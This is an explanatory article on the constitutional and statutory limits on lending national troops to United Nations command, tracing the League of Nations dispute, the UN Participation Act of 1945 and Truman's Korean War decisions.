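# Domestic legal limits on placing national troops under United Nations command

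## What it means to put troops under UN command

Domestic legal limits on UN command are the constitutional rules, statutes, executive directives and court rulings that determine whether a state may lend soldiers to the United Nations, and on what terms. The UN has no army, so its peacekeepers come from national armies, and each government that sends them needs the authority to do so under its own law. Some governments can decide alone, while others need a parliamentary vote first. The same rules would apply to lending troops to an international AI authority, a proposed body that would set limits on AI development and, in some versions, call on states for armed enforcement.

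Arguments about UN command tend to confuse three legal questions. The first is who may decide to send the troops, which depends on each state's constitution and statutes. The second is who may direct them once they arrive, which depends on the terms on which the state provides them and on the UN's command rules. The third is who is responsible for what they do, for example if a patrol kills a bystander or a unit abandons the people it was guarding. The sending state's criminal law and the international law of responsibility govern that question. Answering one question does not settle the others. For example, a parliament can properly approve a deployment and the UN commander can stay within his authority, but a court may still hold the sending state liable.

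### The forces that the Charter planned

The founders of the UN intended something much closer to a standing army than what exists today. Under Article 42 of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council may use air, sea or land forces to maintain or restore peace if it considers sanctions and other measures short of force inadequate. In Article 43, all members undertake to make armed forces, assistance and facilities, including rights of passage, available to the Council "on its call and in accordance with a special agreement or agreements". Each agreement would set the numbers and types of troops, their readiness and their general location. Under Article 45, members would also hold air contingents ready for urgent use. Article 44 requires the Council, before calling on troops from a state without a Council seat, to invite that state to take part in decisions about how to use them.

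Under the third paragraph of Article 43, the agreements are subject to ratification by the signatory states "in accordance with their respective constitutional processes". A state that joins the UN therefore makes a general promise to supply forces, but the promise has no definite content until the state signs an agreement, and the agreement does not bind the state until it has approved it through its own constitutional process. The drafters of the Charter thus built in national control over the supply of troops, including a legislature's power to vote down an Article 43 agreement.

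The drafters settled much less about command. Article 47 creates a Military Staff Committee, made up of the chiefs of staff of the Council's five permanent members or their representatives. The committee advises the Council and is responsible, under the Council, for the "strategic direction" of the forces at its disposal. Strategic direction means the broad aims and plans of a campaign. Article 47 has one sentence on who would command the troops: "Questions relating to the command of such forces shall be worked out subsequently."

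Nobody worked them out, because the forces were never created. In an early volume of its repertory of practice, which records how UN organs apply the Charter, the United Nations noted a single attempt to draw up a plan for Article 43 and no agreement negotiated or signed. Harvard Law School (2024), in a primer on these articles, attributed the failure to the pressures of the Cold War. The scheme did not revive after the Cold War ended. According to a later volume of the repertory, the subject stayed on the Council's list of pending matters until it was removed in 1997, with still no agreement concluded.

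A system of lending troops developed in place of the plan. The Council sets up a mission, the Secretary-General looks for troops, and governments offer them or decline. The United Nations (1991) published a model agreement for states that contribute personnel and equipment, after the General Assembly had asked that it stay flexible enough for different circumstances. A troop-contributing state today also signs a memorandum of understanding. The stated purpose of the model memorandum is to set the administrative, logistical and financial terms of the contribution, along with standards of conduct. The memorandum is a contract for one contingent in one mission and does not commit the state to provide troops whenever the Council asks.

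### Who gives orders to a borrowed battalion

The term "UN command" is misleading, because a state that puts troops under it keeps most of what soldiers mean by command. The Congressional Research Service's *Peacekeeping* (2001) distinguishes full command from operational control. Full command covers everything a state does with its forces, including operations, logistics, training, discipline, morale and welfare. The leader of a multinational force normally receives only operational control, which is authority to organise, coordinate and direct the agreed tasks of the units he has been lent, for a set time and mission. He may not promote or discipline anyone, divide a unit's supplies or change its internal organisation. *Peacekeeping* adds that another country would hardly want responsibility for American soldiers' pay, courts martial and long-term medical care even if it could have it.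 American soldiers in such a force swear no oath to the UN, and they keep their national uniform even if they add a UN patch and blue beret.

The UN sets out its own terms for these levels in the policy *Authority, Command and Control in United Nations Peacekeeping Operations* (United Nations, 2019). The policy was due for review in 2021, but UN trainers were still teaching from it in *How Peacekeeping Operations Work* (United Nations, 2026).

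| Level of authority | Term in the 2019 policy | Who holds it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full command | No UN equivalent | The sending state | Everything, including discipline, promotion, pay and withdrawal |
| Overall direction of the mission | UN operational authority | The Secretary-General and, through him, the civilian or military head of mission | Use of the contingent within the Council's mandate, the agreed period and the mission area |
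| Operational control | UN operational command and control | The force commander, who may delegate it | Giving tasks and objectives to units and parts of units |
| Tactical control | UN tactical command and control | Sector and unit commanders | Local movements and activities needed for an assigned task |
| The part of full command that a state exercises inside the mission | Administrative control | The senior national officer, or national contingent commander | Personnel, supply and services |

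Suppose a state lends the UN a battalion of 800 infantry, in four companies, for one year.

Patrols are a tactical matter. The force commander passes authority down a chain that normally runs through a sector or brigade headquarters to the battalion. A brigadier from a third country may tell the battalion to watch a certain road, and the battalion's commanding officer, a national of the lending state, then decides which platoon goes and when. He gives that order as part of the UN chain of command, even though he and his soldiers all serve the same country. UN headquarters issues the mission's rules of engagement, which determine when soldiers may open fire.

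The force commander can assign tasks to units and parts of units, consulting the national contingent commander "as appropriate", but redeploying troops within the mission area, such as moving a company to another town, requires the head of mission's agreement. Nobody in the UN chain of command can send the company to a country outside the mission area, because the state never handed over that authority. The two accounts of operational control differ somewhat on splitting units. The UN policy extends the force commander's authority to "sub-units", which would include a single company, while the Congressional Research Service, working from American military definitions, lists separating units among the things a multinational commander may not do. A state that wants its battalion kept whole therefore has good reason to write that into its terms before the troops leave.

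If a national contingent commander thinks an order to move troops is wrong, for example because it would leave a company more exposed than his army's doctrine allows, he can raise it with the force commander and then with the head of mission. If that fails, he can refer it to his own government, which may take it up with the head of UN peace operations in New York. He may not take orders from home in the meantime. Under UN policy, personnel under UN operational control "must not act on national direction or instruction", and they must tell their UN superiors at once if they receive such an instruction. If the instruction contradicts UN orders, the mission reports it to headquarters, which raises it with the government concerned.

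The UN has only a diplomatic remedy when an officer obeys his capital instead of his force commander. It cannot punish him because it has no court martial. Under the United Nations' *Implementation of amendments on conduct and discipline* (2011), members of a national contingent are subject to their own government's exclusive jurisdiction for crimes and to its disciplinary jurisdiction for other misconduct. The UN can press that government to act. When the UN notifies the sending state of a serious allegation and requests a national investigator, the state has ten working days to reply that it will investigate. If it declines or does not reply, the UN may run its own administrative inquiry and send the findings to that government. The UN can also send a soldier home early, but his own state decides whether he faces trial.

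The sending state can also bring the whole battalion home. Under the 2019 policy, UN operational authority lasts for an agreed period, and a state that wants to leave sooner must give "adequate prior notification". The policy does not require the UN's consent or specify how many days' notice to give. The power to withdraw affects the orders given during the mission, because a force commander who knows that a government can pull its battalion out will hesitate to give it a task that the government dislikes.

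If the patrol shoots a civilian, the soldier answers to his own state's courts, as above. Compensation is a separate matter. To decide whether the UN or the state owes it, international lawyers ask who had effective control, meaning who actually directed the conduct. The formal chain of command is evidence of effective control but not conclusive. The case for UN responsibility is strong if the patrol followed a UN order, but responsibility may well shift to the state if the battalion commander had quietly taken an instruction from his defence ministry.

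### Forces that the Council authorises but does not direct

All of this concerns a force that the UN itself directs. The Council can instead pass a resolution that permits states to use force and leaves the command to them. Article 48 lets it have all or some members carry out its decisions, and Article 53 lets it use regional organisations, which may not take enforcement action without its authorisation. Because it has no Article 43 forces, the Council has relied on this method for large-scale fighting.

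The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 worked this way. The Council authorised the use of force, the United States supplied the senior commander, and the Secretary-General was not in the chain of command. States within such a coalition still lend units to each other. The Congressional Research Service notes that an American brigade served under the operational control of a French commander during that campaign.

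The distinction matters in politics because objections in Congress centred on the UN, even though far more American troops served under foreign commanders elsewhere. On 1 November 2001, according to the same paper, about 6,515 American troops were serving under a French general in Kosovo, in a NATO force that the Security Council had authorised. About 865 more were serving under a Canadian in the Sinai, in an observer force separate from the UN. Only 43 were in UN operations, spread over seven missions. American troops had served under foreign command in at least seventeen operations since 1900, and members of Congress worried much less about NATO officers, with whom American forces had trained for decades.

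The difference affects all three legal questions. A constitution may apply the same rules to sending troops to either kind of force, or it may have special rules for UN service. In an authorised coalition, states or an alliance such as NATO keep direction of the troops, so the UN's ban on national instructions does not apply. They will usually keep responsibility too.

### Why a treaty duty is not a power to deploy

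Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to accept and carry out the Security Council's decisions. This promise does not by itself allow a government to send troops in response to a Council resolution without meeting the requirements of its own constitution.

A Security Council resolution that merely authorises force does not oblige states to take part. On the usual reading of the Charter, the Council also cannot compel a state to supply troops without an Article 43 agreement, because Article 43 makes the duty depend on one. Even if a binding duty existed, it would fall on the state as a whole and would not settle which part of the state has the power to perform it. Similarly, Article 17 obliges members to bear the UN's expenses as the General Assembly apportions them, but a finance minister whose constitution requires parliament to approve spending cannot pay without that approval.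 If parliament refuses, the state is in default, but the minister still has no power to pay.

Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) bars a state from invoking its internal law to justify a failure to perform a treaty. A government can therefore have an international obligation that it cannot lawfully meet under domestic law, and both the obligation and the domestic law still apply.

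Some constitutions make treaties part of domestic law on ratification, and American officials after 1950 argued that the UN Charter was therefore law that the President had a duty to execute. This argument has some force where a treaty provision is definite enough for an official to apply as it stands. It is weaker for the supply of troops, because the Charter does not name the national organ that may send them, and its one article on the subject leaves the matter to each state's constitutional processes.

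Article 43 requires states to ratify an agreement to supply troops but does not cover the calls for troops that would follow. A legislature might approve an agreement once and let the executive answer every later call within its limits, or it might insist on a new vote each time soldiers were to fight. The US Congress had to choose between those readings in the UN Participation Act of December 1945. A generation earlier, a dispute over much the same point had helped keep the United States out of the League of Nations.

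## 1919–1945: from the League of Nations dispute to the UN Participation Act

### Article 10 and the Lodge reservation

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had no scheme for lending troops. Article 10 of its Covenant, which formed the first part of the Treaty of Versailles, contained a broader promise to respect and preserve members' territory and political independence against external aggression. The League's Council was to advise members on how to fulfill it. American senators wanted to know whether this committed the United States to fight for distant borders, and who in Washington would decide.

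Opposition to the League of Nations began before negotiators had finished its constitution. Early in 1919, Senator Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts offered a resolution against accepting it "in the form now proposed", as Time magazine recalled during the Second World War. By November Lodge, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, was attaching conditions to the treaty. Under his reservation on Article 10, the United States would assume no obligation to defend another country's territory or independence, or to use its army or navy under any article of the treaty, unless Congress provided for it in the particular case by an act or joint resolution. Because both kinds of measure need a majority in each house, the reservation would have given the House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties, a vote on every use of force for the League.

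President Woodrow Wilson told senators that Article 10 created a moral obligation, not a legal one, and that Congress would remain free to judge each case. This weakened his objection to Lodge's reservation, which took nothing away if Congress was already free. His better argument was that a guarantee would not deter anyone if the strongest guarantor announced in advance that it might not act. Lodge's supporters worried that once a President had agreed in the League's Council that the country ought to fight, Congress would have to choose between war and a broken promise, and so would not be free in practice. Both arguments came up again in 1945.

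In November 1919 the Senate rejected the treaty both with and without Lodge's reservations. On 19 March 1920 senators voted 49 to 35 for a version with reservations, seven votes short of the required two-thirds, after Wilson urged his supporters to oppose it. Article 10 was not the only issue, as Wilson and Lodge also detested each other. The Council on Foreign Relations says fear for Congress's war power helped defeat the treaty, which seems about right.

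### Treaty, statute or the President alone

By 1945 many senators thought that staying out of the League had helped to bring on the Second World War, and public opinion had shifted with them. Gallup's institute found that support among Americans for joining a world organisation with police power rose from 26 per cent in 1937 to 59 per cent in 1942 and 81 per cent in April 1945. Robert Turner, a national security lawyer, collected these figures and much of the congressional debate in *Truman, Korea, and the Constitution* (1996). He was defending President Truman's decision to fight in Korea without a vote in Congress and chose his quotations with that in mind, but he also quotes the dissenters at length.

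President Roosevelt had also tried to avoid Wilson's mistakes. Four of the eight delegates he chose to negotiate the UN Charter in San Francisco were the chairmen and senior Republicans of the two congressional foreign affairs committees. The Charter was also easier for senators to accept than the League Covenant had been in 1919, because Article 43 left troop numbers to later agreements and a vote for the Charter did not commit any specific units. The debate then shifted to who would approve those agreements.

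Whether an agreement was submitted as a treaty or a statute could decide whether it survived. With all 96 senators voting in 1945, a treaty needed 64 votes, so 33 opponents could block it. A statute needed only a majority of those voting in each house. The 49 to 35 vote in favor of the League treaty fell short of two-thirds, but the same vote would have easily passed a joint resolution in the Senate.

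John Foster Dulles, the lawyer who later became Secretary of State, told the Foreign Relations Committee that the agreements would go through as formal treaties. Several senators preferred a joint resolution because the Constitution gives the relevant powers to both houses. Senator Scott Lucas of Illinois cited the powers to raise armies and to make rules for governing them. Senator Joseph Ball of Minnesota went further and argued that neither a presidential agreement nor a treaty approved by the Senate alone could override the power to make those rules. Tom Connally, the committee's chairman, had a more political reason, which was that keeping forces costs money and the House "always claims the right to have a hand in appropriations". Turner notes that the power to declare war came up only occasionally.

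Senator Robert Taft of Ohio saw a difficulty with the joint resolution. He said that if the President could make such an agreement outside the treaty process, he could also make it without Congress. Taft knew of no rule that would stop the agreement from taking effect before Congress approved it, and he thought the agreements should count as treaties. Connally agreed that the Charter left the method to each country and that in some countries the executive might well act alone, but hardly anyone in the Senate wanted that for the United States.

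Truman ended the argument from Potsdam, where he was meeting the Soviet and British leaders. His message of 27 July 1945 appears in the Congressional Record for 28 July, the day the Senate was due to vote on the Charter. He noted that many senators thought either method of approval lawful, that the choice was his, and that the Senate wished to know it before voting. He wrote that when an agreement had been negotiated, "it will be my purpose to ask the Congress by appropriate legislation to approve" it. The Senate approved the Charter that day by 89 votes to 2.

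The message stated one President's intention, and a successor could have chosen differently. It did not persuade everyone, and Taft repeated his view that such agreements should be treaties in the Senate after the clerks had received it. But the message removed the risk that a third of the Senate could block an agreement, and it gave the House a vote. It did not address Lodge's question of whether Congress would vote again each time the troops went to fight.

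### Section 6, clause by clause

The U.S. Congress turned Truman's undertaking into law in the *United Nations Participation Act of 1945* and also answered the second question. Section 6 has two sentences, and the second ends with a proviso, a limiting clause that begins "Provided".

In the first sentence of section 6, Congress authorises the President to negotiate one or more agreements with the Security Council, "subject to the approval of the Congress by appropriate Act or joint resolution". The President may therefore negotiate alone, but both houses must vote to approve an agreement. Taft could not find this requirement in July. The list of what an agreement must settle follows Article 43 almost word for word.

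Under the second sentence, the President "shall not be deemed to require the authorization of the Congress" to supply troops to the Council if four conditions are met. Congress must already have approved an agreement, the Council must have called for the troops, the purpose must be action under Article 42 (the Council's own use of force), and the agreement must cover the forces supplied. The President can then send American soldiers into combat without another vote in Congress.

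The wording is oddly indirect. Congress could have written that the President "is authorised" to supply the forces, as it did for the negotiations. Lawyers can read "shall not be deemed to require" as a delegation, which gives the President only the power Congress granted. They can also read it as an acknowledgement that he never needed permission, because he would be carrying out a treaty or using his own constitutional powers. Both readings lead to the same result as long as a call for forces stays within an agreement.

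Under the proviso to section 6 of the UN Participation Act, nothing in the section "shall be construed as an authorization" to supply the Security Council with forces beyond those in its agreement with the United States. This rule of interpretation stops a President from citing section 6 as authority for a larger force. It does not prohibit a larger force, so a President who believes he has authority from another source may still claim it.

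Neither section 6 of the UN Participation Act nor Article 43 of the UN Charter covers command. Congress could have controlled it only by refusing to approve an agreement that left the question open or gave a foreign commander too much authority.

Two neighbouring sections strengthened the President's position. Under section 3, the American representative at the UN votes as the President instructs, and the United States has a veto in the Security Council. The Council could therefore never call for American troops against the President's wishes, and a President who wanted to send them could have the representative vote for the call and then answer it. Section 4 required the President to report to Congress at least once a year and to make special reports on enforcement decisions. Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado asked whether the President should also have to keep Congress "currently advised"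 while such a decision was under consideration. Arthur Vandenberg, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, thought this requirement impractical because the Council might need secrecy. Congress has since tightened the reporting duty. As amended to December 2022, the Act requires monthly consultation on peacekeeping and normally 15 days' notice before the Council votes on a new operation.

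Suppose Congress had approved an agreement for 20,000 troops under section 6. If one state had invaded another a year later and the Council had called for 15,000 Americans under Article 42, the President could have sent them without asking Congress, because Congress had already consented by approving the agreement. Members who disliked that particular war could have refused money or tried to change the law, but they would have had no vote on the deployment itself.

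The war then spreads and the Council calls for 30,000 more troops. Because the agreement pledges forces held ready, its figure is naturally read as a limit on the number serving at any one time. On that reading, with 15,000 already in the field, only 5,000 of the promised troops remain. The President can send those on his own, but section 6 gives him no authority to send the other 25,000, even though his own representative voted for the call. To supply them, he must get Congress to approve a larger agreement or pass a separate authorisation, or else claim a power of his own.

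| Call from the Council | Section 6 as Congress passed it | If Congress had to vote on each use |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 troops for Article 42 action | President may send all of them | Vote needed for all 15,000 |
| 30,000 more while the first 15,000 are still serving | President may send 5,000; no authority under the section for 25,000 | Vote needed for all 30,000 |
| 30,000 after the first 15,000 have come home | President may send 20,000; no authority under the section for 10,000 | Vote needed for all 30,000 |
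| 15,000 troops when no agreement exists | No authority under the section for any | Vote needed for all 15,000 |

The agreement limits the type of forces as well as their number. If it promised infantry and the Council asked for bombers, the bombers would be additional forces and the proviso would apply to them. A request for 50 officers to watch a ceasefire that both sides had accepted would also fall outside the second sentence, because it would not be Article 42 action. Congress dealt with such small non-combat missions in 1949, in what is now section 7.

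### Wheeler's demand for a second vote

Senator Burton Wheeler of Montana wanted roughly what the right-hand column of the table shows. On 4 December 1945, the last day of the Senate's debate on the bill, he moved an amendment that would have barred the President from supplying any forces for Article 42 action unless Congress had approved "in the specific case in which the Council proposed to take action". The amendment was very close to Lodge's reservation, but it applied to a domestic statute rather than a treaty. Wheeler had voted for the Charter when the Senate approved it four months earlier.

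Wheeler objected on constitutional grounds that Congress alone may declare war, and he argued that neither popularity nor a treaty could transfer that power to the President. When Senator Claude Pepper of Florida challenged him in July to find any evidence that the public opposed a UN with the power to use force, Wheeler replied that he was not interested in polls and had sworn to uphold the Constitution. He accepted, however, that not every use of arms is a war requiring a declaration, and that a country under attack may defend itself at once.

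The remaining dispute concerned fighting that the United States would enter by choice. In July, Lucas had given the example of a quarrel between Bulgaria and Romania that threatened the peace of Europe but no American life or property. He thought the President had no authority to send troops there without the Charter, but would have it under the Charter. When Senator J. William Fulbright of Arkansas asked whether Congress could then forbid the President to use the forces, Lucas said he did not agree with that at all. Lucas counted this new power in the Charter's favour, but it was what anyone who shared Wheeler's view of the war power objected to.

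Several opponents of the amendment argued that the country had already made its decision. Senator James Tunnell of Delaware said that the obligation could hardly be stated more plainly, and that having to go back to Congress every time would destroy the UN's usefulness. Others argued that going back to Congress would take too long. Connally described a President taking an emergency back to Congress while the invasion ran its course. Senator William Knowland of California noted that the Senate had spent about five days on this bill, roughly the time it took Germany to overrun the Netherlands in 1940.

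Knowland's comparison was an effective argument for letting the President act first, but it doesn't justify denying Congress a vote, since a statute can allow an emergency deployment and require approval within a fixed period. Taft proposed such a time limit for economic sanctions the same day. The need for speed is also a weak argument in a slow crisis, or when a second call for troops comes a year into a war.

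The opponents' most important argument was that fighting for the Security Council would not be war. The Foreign Relations Committee had made this argument in its report on the Charter, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee repeated it when it recommended the Participation Act. Turner's letter *To the Co-Editors in Chief* (1996), a short version of his case in the *American Journal of International Law*, quotes the central passage. The committee wrote that enforcement by these forces "would not be an act of war" and that the Charter therefore did not affect Congress's exclusive power to declare war. It added that requiring a vote in each case would violate the spirit of both the Charter and the Constitution.

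Members often compared the proposed force to the police. Pepper tried to distinguish policing from war by scale. He said that 100,000 troops at a cost of $1 billion would be an international police force, while four million troops at $300 billion would be a war, and only Congress could commit the country to that. But nobody knew how large the force would be. Dulles had told the Foreign Relations Committee that the American contingent might amount to half the Air Force or half the Navy. In the House, Representative Robsion of Kentucky asked whether there would not be a war if the other side fought back. Representative Jarman, defending the bill, conceded that fighting that spread far enough would be a war, though not an aggressive one. His concession meant that the committee's formula could not cover every case, and a label fixed in advance probably could not have settled whether a particular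 campaign was a war.

Senators also cited historical precedent, but their figures varied. Vandenberg said that Presidents had used force without consulting Congress 72 times in 150 years, Lucas said more than a hundred, and Connally said about 140. According to a leading scholar of the period quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, such lists consisted mostly of fights with pirates, small naval landings, and pursuits of bandits and cattle rustlers across the Mexican border. These are poor precedents for sending a large army to fight another state's army.

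Taft disliked the bill but still voted against Wheeler's amendment. He objected to section 3. In his view, the decisive step came when the American representative voted in the Council for the use of force, because the country was then "morally and legally obligated" to follow through. Lodge's supporters had foreseen the same problem in 1919. Taft thought that if Congress wanted control, it had to set rules for how the President instructed his representative to vote.

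Wheeler's amendment received nine votes. Turner reports a majority against it of more than seven to one, which means at least 64 senators opposed it. The Senate then passed the bill by 65 to 7, with Taft among the seven, and the House passed it two weeks later by 344 to 15 after a two-hour debate. The Act became law on 20 December. The Timaru Herald's *U.S. Part in United Nations* (1945), a brief New Zealand newspaper report, said that the Senate had rejected a requirement for a vote on each use of troops and that the President would need approval only for their numbers and types.

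Scholars still dispute how much the amendment's defeat proves. Turner was answering Fisher's *The Korean War* (1995), which in his account rests on the claims that the Constitution requires Congress to approve in advance any use of force against a foreign government and that the Charter created no duty to fight without an Article 43 agreement. Turner replies that the 1945 debates support neither claim. He cites an exchange in which Tunnell asked what would happen if no agreement were ever made, and Lucas answered that the country would still be "legally and morally bound to furnish forces of some kind". Given the vote on Wheeler's amendment, Turner finds it "simply not credible" that senators expected the President to return for permission each time.

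Turner is plainly right about forces covered by an approved agreement, since section 6 provides as much. His argument is weaker for forces that no agreement covers. The committee's statement that enforcement was not war referred to troops promised under Article 43, which Congress would already have voted on. Turner admits this in a footnote but considers the difference immaterial, reasoning that if troops lent to the Council are not at war, neither are the same troops doing the same job under American command. That may be good logic about the word "war", but it does not explain the proviso, which Congress added to keep the President from treating the Act as consent to anything beyond the agreed force. Lucas's answer to Tunnell was one senator's opinion, given months before Congress settled the wording of section 6.

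The Council on Foreign Relations takes nearly the opposite view of the same events. It holds that the votes of 1945 rested on an explicit understanding that UN membership did not override Congress's war power. The committee's report also partly supports this view, because the committee stated that the power was unaffected. But the committee reasoned that enforcement would not count as war, so Congress kept its power in principle while the committee gave a reason never to use it against a UN operation. The dispute has lasted partly because both sides can quote the report honestly.

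In 1949 Ernest Gross, a State Department official, told a House committee that American military personnel could not be made available to foreign powers or organisations "except by authority of law". Turner is unsure of the constitutional basis for this. He suggests that it fits a rule under which the President needs a statute to place troops under the Security Council's control, but not to send the same troops under American command in support of a Council resolution. If that is correct, the 1945 Act restricts the President more in lending troops to the UN than in sending them to fight alongside it.

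### Sanctions without a new law

Congress was far less cautious about economic measures. Under section 5 of the Act, the President may apply sanctions whenever the Council calls on the United States to do so under Article 41, the Charter's provision for measures short of force. He may investigate, regulate or prohibit trade and other economic relations with any foreign country, as well as rail, sea, air, postal, telegraphic and radio links. The power applies "notwithstanding the provisions of any other law". Anyone who wilfully violated his orders could be fined up to $10,000, and individuals could also be imprisoned for up to ten years. The government could seize the goods and ships involved.

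Section 5 lets the President enforce a Council embargo without the kind of agreement that section 6 requires for troops. It does not list countries, set a ceiling or require any approval by Congress after 1945. If the Council had ordered an embargo the week after the Act became law, the President could have cut off the trade by executive order and prosecuted the smugglers. He could not have supplied any troops under section 6 that week, even if the Council had called for 15,000, because no agreement was yet in place.

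The contrast is a little surprising, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce as clearly as the power to declare war. Senator Leverett Saltonstall of Massachusetts asked Connally whether Congress could override an embargo imposed by the President. "There would be a terrible row, I should think," Connally answered, and the only remedies he could suggest were repealing the Act or defeating the President at the next election. Taft complained that Congress was giving one man the power to ruin American trade or another nation's economy without guidance on how to use it. He proposed an amendment that day to end the legal effect of sanctions after three months unless Congress authorised them within that time. The Senate rejected it on a voice vote.

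The President could use section 5 from the first day because it required only a decision of the Council. Section 6 required an agreement, and the President never had one to submit. Because no forces had been agreed, any troops a President supplied for Article 42 action would have been in addition to the agreed forces. The second sentence of section 6, which Wheeler and his opponents had fought over, therefore had nothing to apply to. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Truman had to look for his authority outside the Act.

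## From Korea to Libya: whether a Security Council decision can replace a vote in Congress

The Security Council's permanent members could not agree on the size and make-up of the forces that Article 43 called for, and by 1948 they had stopped trying.

Section 6 of the UN Participation Act stayed in force, but there were no troop agreements for it to cover. If the Council asked for troops, the President could ask Congress for a new law or claim that the Constitution or the Charter already gave him the power to send them. Members of Congress had said little about which he should do, because nearly all of them had expected the agreements to be made.

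### Section 7: observers, guards and technicians

The first American servicemen to work for the UN served in noncombat roles. By 1949 they were helping with transport and communications for UN commissions that were trying to settle disputes in Palestine, Kashmir, Indonesia, the Balkans and Korea. According to Turner, members of Congress accepted that the President could lend such men on his own authority. But without a statute the men could not accept certain UN allowances, and the United States was losing an estimated $200,000 to $300,000 in reimbursements.

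In October 1949, the U.S. Congress added section 7 to the United Nations Participation Act. When the UN asks for "cooperative action" and the President finds that complying is consistent with the national interest, he may lend military personnel as observers, guards or "in any noncombatant capacity". They may support only activities that aim to settle disputes peacefully and do not involve the use of armed forces under Chapter VII, the enforcement part of the Charter. No more than 1,000 may serve at once. The UN is supposed to pay the cost, though the President may waive repayment.

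The ceiling of 1,000 covers all missions together, so if 600 Americans are serving in one mission and 300 in another, the President can lend only 100 more. These cannot include an infantry company ordered to hold a road against attackers, because its job is combat. They probably cannot include radio operators either, if the operators are supporting a force that the Council has sent to fight under Chapter VII. These limits did not seem restrictive in 1949, when the number on loan had never passed 452. Both houses approved the change by voice vote.

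Congress also amended the proviso in section 6 to make an exception for section 7. The amended Act authorised the President to lend the UN up to 1,000 non-combatants, but no other troops without an Article 43 agreement. This was the law when North Korea invaded the South eight months later.

### Truman's decisions, June and July 1950

The news reached Washington on the evening of Saturday 24 June. The Council met the next afternoon without the Soviet Union, which could not cast a veto because it was boycotting the Council in a dispute over China's seat. The Council found a breach of the peace, called on North Korea to withdraw, and called on UN members to "render every assistance", without mentioning military force.

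On Monday night Truman ordered American aircraft and ships to support the South Koreans, but not north of the 38th parallel, which divided the peninsula. On Tuesday morning he told congressional leaders and then the public. That night the Council recommended military help for South Korea. On Friday 30 June Truman committed ground troops. A week later the Council recommended that states sending forces place them under a single command led by the United States.

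American planes had their orders on Monday night, a day before the Council recommended military help. *When History Becomes Precedent in the OLC*, a historian's essay on the legal blog Balkinization, adds that someone edited the State Department's legal memorandum before publication in a way that hid the timing. Fisher, Turner's opponent in the argument over Korea, pressed the same point in *The Korean War* and quoted Truman's later answer when asked whether he would have fought without UN backing: "No question about it." Turner's reply is "so what?" Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of collective self-defence until the Council acts, so the United States could help South Korea without waiting for a resolution. That is a good answer under international law, but it is awkward for anybody who thinks the Council's decision stood in for a vote in Congress, because the planes had their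 orders before the Council made that decision.

Truman asked Tom Connally, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whether he would need a declaration of war. Connally replied that a householder may shoot a burglar without going to the police station for permission, and that a long debate in Congress could tie Truman's hands. Accounts differ on Truman's meeting with congressional leaders on Tuesday 27 June. According to an official note, he invited their views on his statement. Senator Smith of New Jersey, who attended and approved of the policy, told the Senate on 28 June that nobody had asked their advice. Senator Taft said the same day that Truman had no legal authority for what he had done, but that he himself would vote for a joint resolution approving it. On 30 June Senator Kenneth Wherry of Nebraska objected that Truman should have consulted both houses before sending ground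 troops.

The administration came close to asking for a vote. On 3 July Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, recommended that Truman report to a joint session of Congress and that members then introduce a resolution approving the action. Scott Lucas, the Senate majority leader, advised against it. He thought the resolution would pass but that the speech might sound like a request for a declaration of war, and he told Truman that many members had urged him to avoid a debate. Truman said he had to be careful not to appear to bypass Congress. He put off the decision and on 19 July sent Congress a written message instead.

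Turner found most of this evidence in declassified records, and it weakens the claim that Truman simply ignored Congress. But consulting a dozen leaders could not replace a vote, because the Constitution gives the power to both houses, and even Acheson's draft resolution would only have approved a war already under way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *President Harry Truman's 1950 Decision to Intervene in Korea* points out that urgency did not rule out a vote, since Congress was in session and had declared war on Japan within hours of Roosevelt's request. On the day of Truman's first announcement, the House cheered and voted 315 to 4 to extend the military draft.

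### The State Department's two arguments from the UN

The State Department's lawyers made the case for the war in a July 1950 memorandum. They relied first on the President's own constitutional powers, listing 85 occasions when Presidents had sent forces abroad without express approval from Congress. The Congressional Research Service noted in *The Declare War Clause, Part 7* (2024) that these ranged from chasing pirates to missions lasting years, but that none approached the scale of the Korean War, which would involve 5.7 million American military personnel. The lawyers also described the fighting as an "international police action" to enforce the Council's resolutions, borrowing a phrase senators had used freely in 1945.

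The lawyers then based two arguments on the UN. The first was that the President had a duty to pursue the Charter's great objectives as far as his powers allowed, because approved treaties are law and he must take care that the laws are faithfully executed. The second was that he could use his existing powers to protect American interests abroad, and that the UN's survival as an effective organisation was "a paramount United States interest".

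If the argument from duty is right, a Council decision can replace a vote in Congress. Under the argument from interest, the decision is only a reason to use a power that the President claims even without it.

Duty was the weaker ground even in 1950. The Council had recommended military help, not ordered it, so the United States would have broken no obligation by staying out. *The Limited War Powers Precedent of the Korean Police Action*, published on the legal website Just Security, also points out that if the Charter is law that the President must execute, then so is Article 2(4), which forbids the use of force against other states except where the Charter allows it. A President who takes power from the Charter ought to accept its prohibitions too, which Presidents have been much less willing to do.

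Another difficulty was that a UN resolution, which Congress had no part in writing, led two senators to abandon what they had thought was a constitutional limit. On 28 June Senator Ralph Flanders of Vermont said that defending South Korea was a police action but that crossing the 38th parallel would be an act of war that needed a vote in Congress. Lucas agreed "wholeheartedly". Both withdrew this view the next day. Flanders had decided that an operation under UN authority could also cross the parallel.

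No court ruled on the administration's theory. Lower courts, some of them hearing life insurance cases, disagreed about whether Korea was legally a "war", and the Supreme Court declined to consider the question. Congress kept extending the draft and approving funds.

### Was section 6 the only lawful route?

Fisher argues that section 6 of the UN Participation Act set out how a President could commit troops to fight for the UN, and that Truman did not follow it. He quotes Sol Bloom, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee and had helped negotiate the Charter. Bloom told the House that the American obligation to supply forces would not take effect until Congress had approved the agreement. Fisher thinks section 7 confirms this reading, because it lets the President act alone only in supplying non-combatants and expressly excludes Chapter VII operations. He concludes that Truman violated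 both the Act's "unambiguous statutory language" and its legislative history.

Turner answers that Congress designed section 6 for a standing UN force that never existed, and did not intend the President to do nothing if Soviet obstruction prevented the agreements. He points to the Charter's other means of resisting aggression: Council recommendations under Article 39, collective self-defence under Article 51, and joint action by the great powers under Article 106 until the agreements take effect. He adds that the International Court of Justice, in its 1962 advisory opinion on UN expenses, refused to accept that the Council was "impotent" in an emergency without the agreements.

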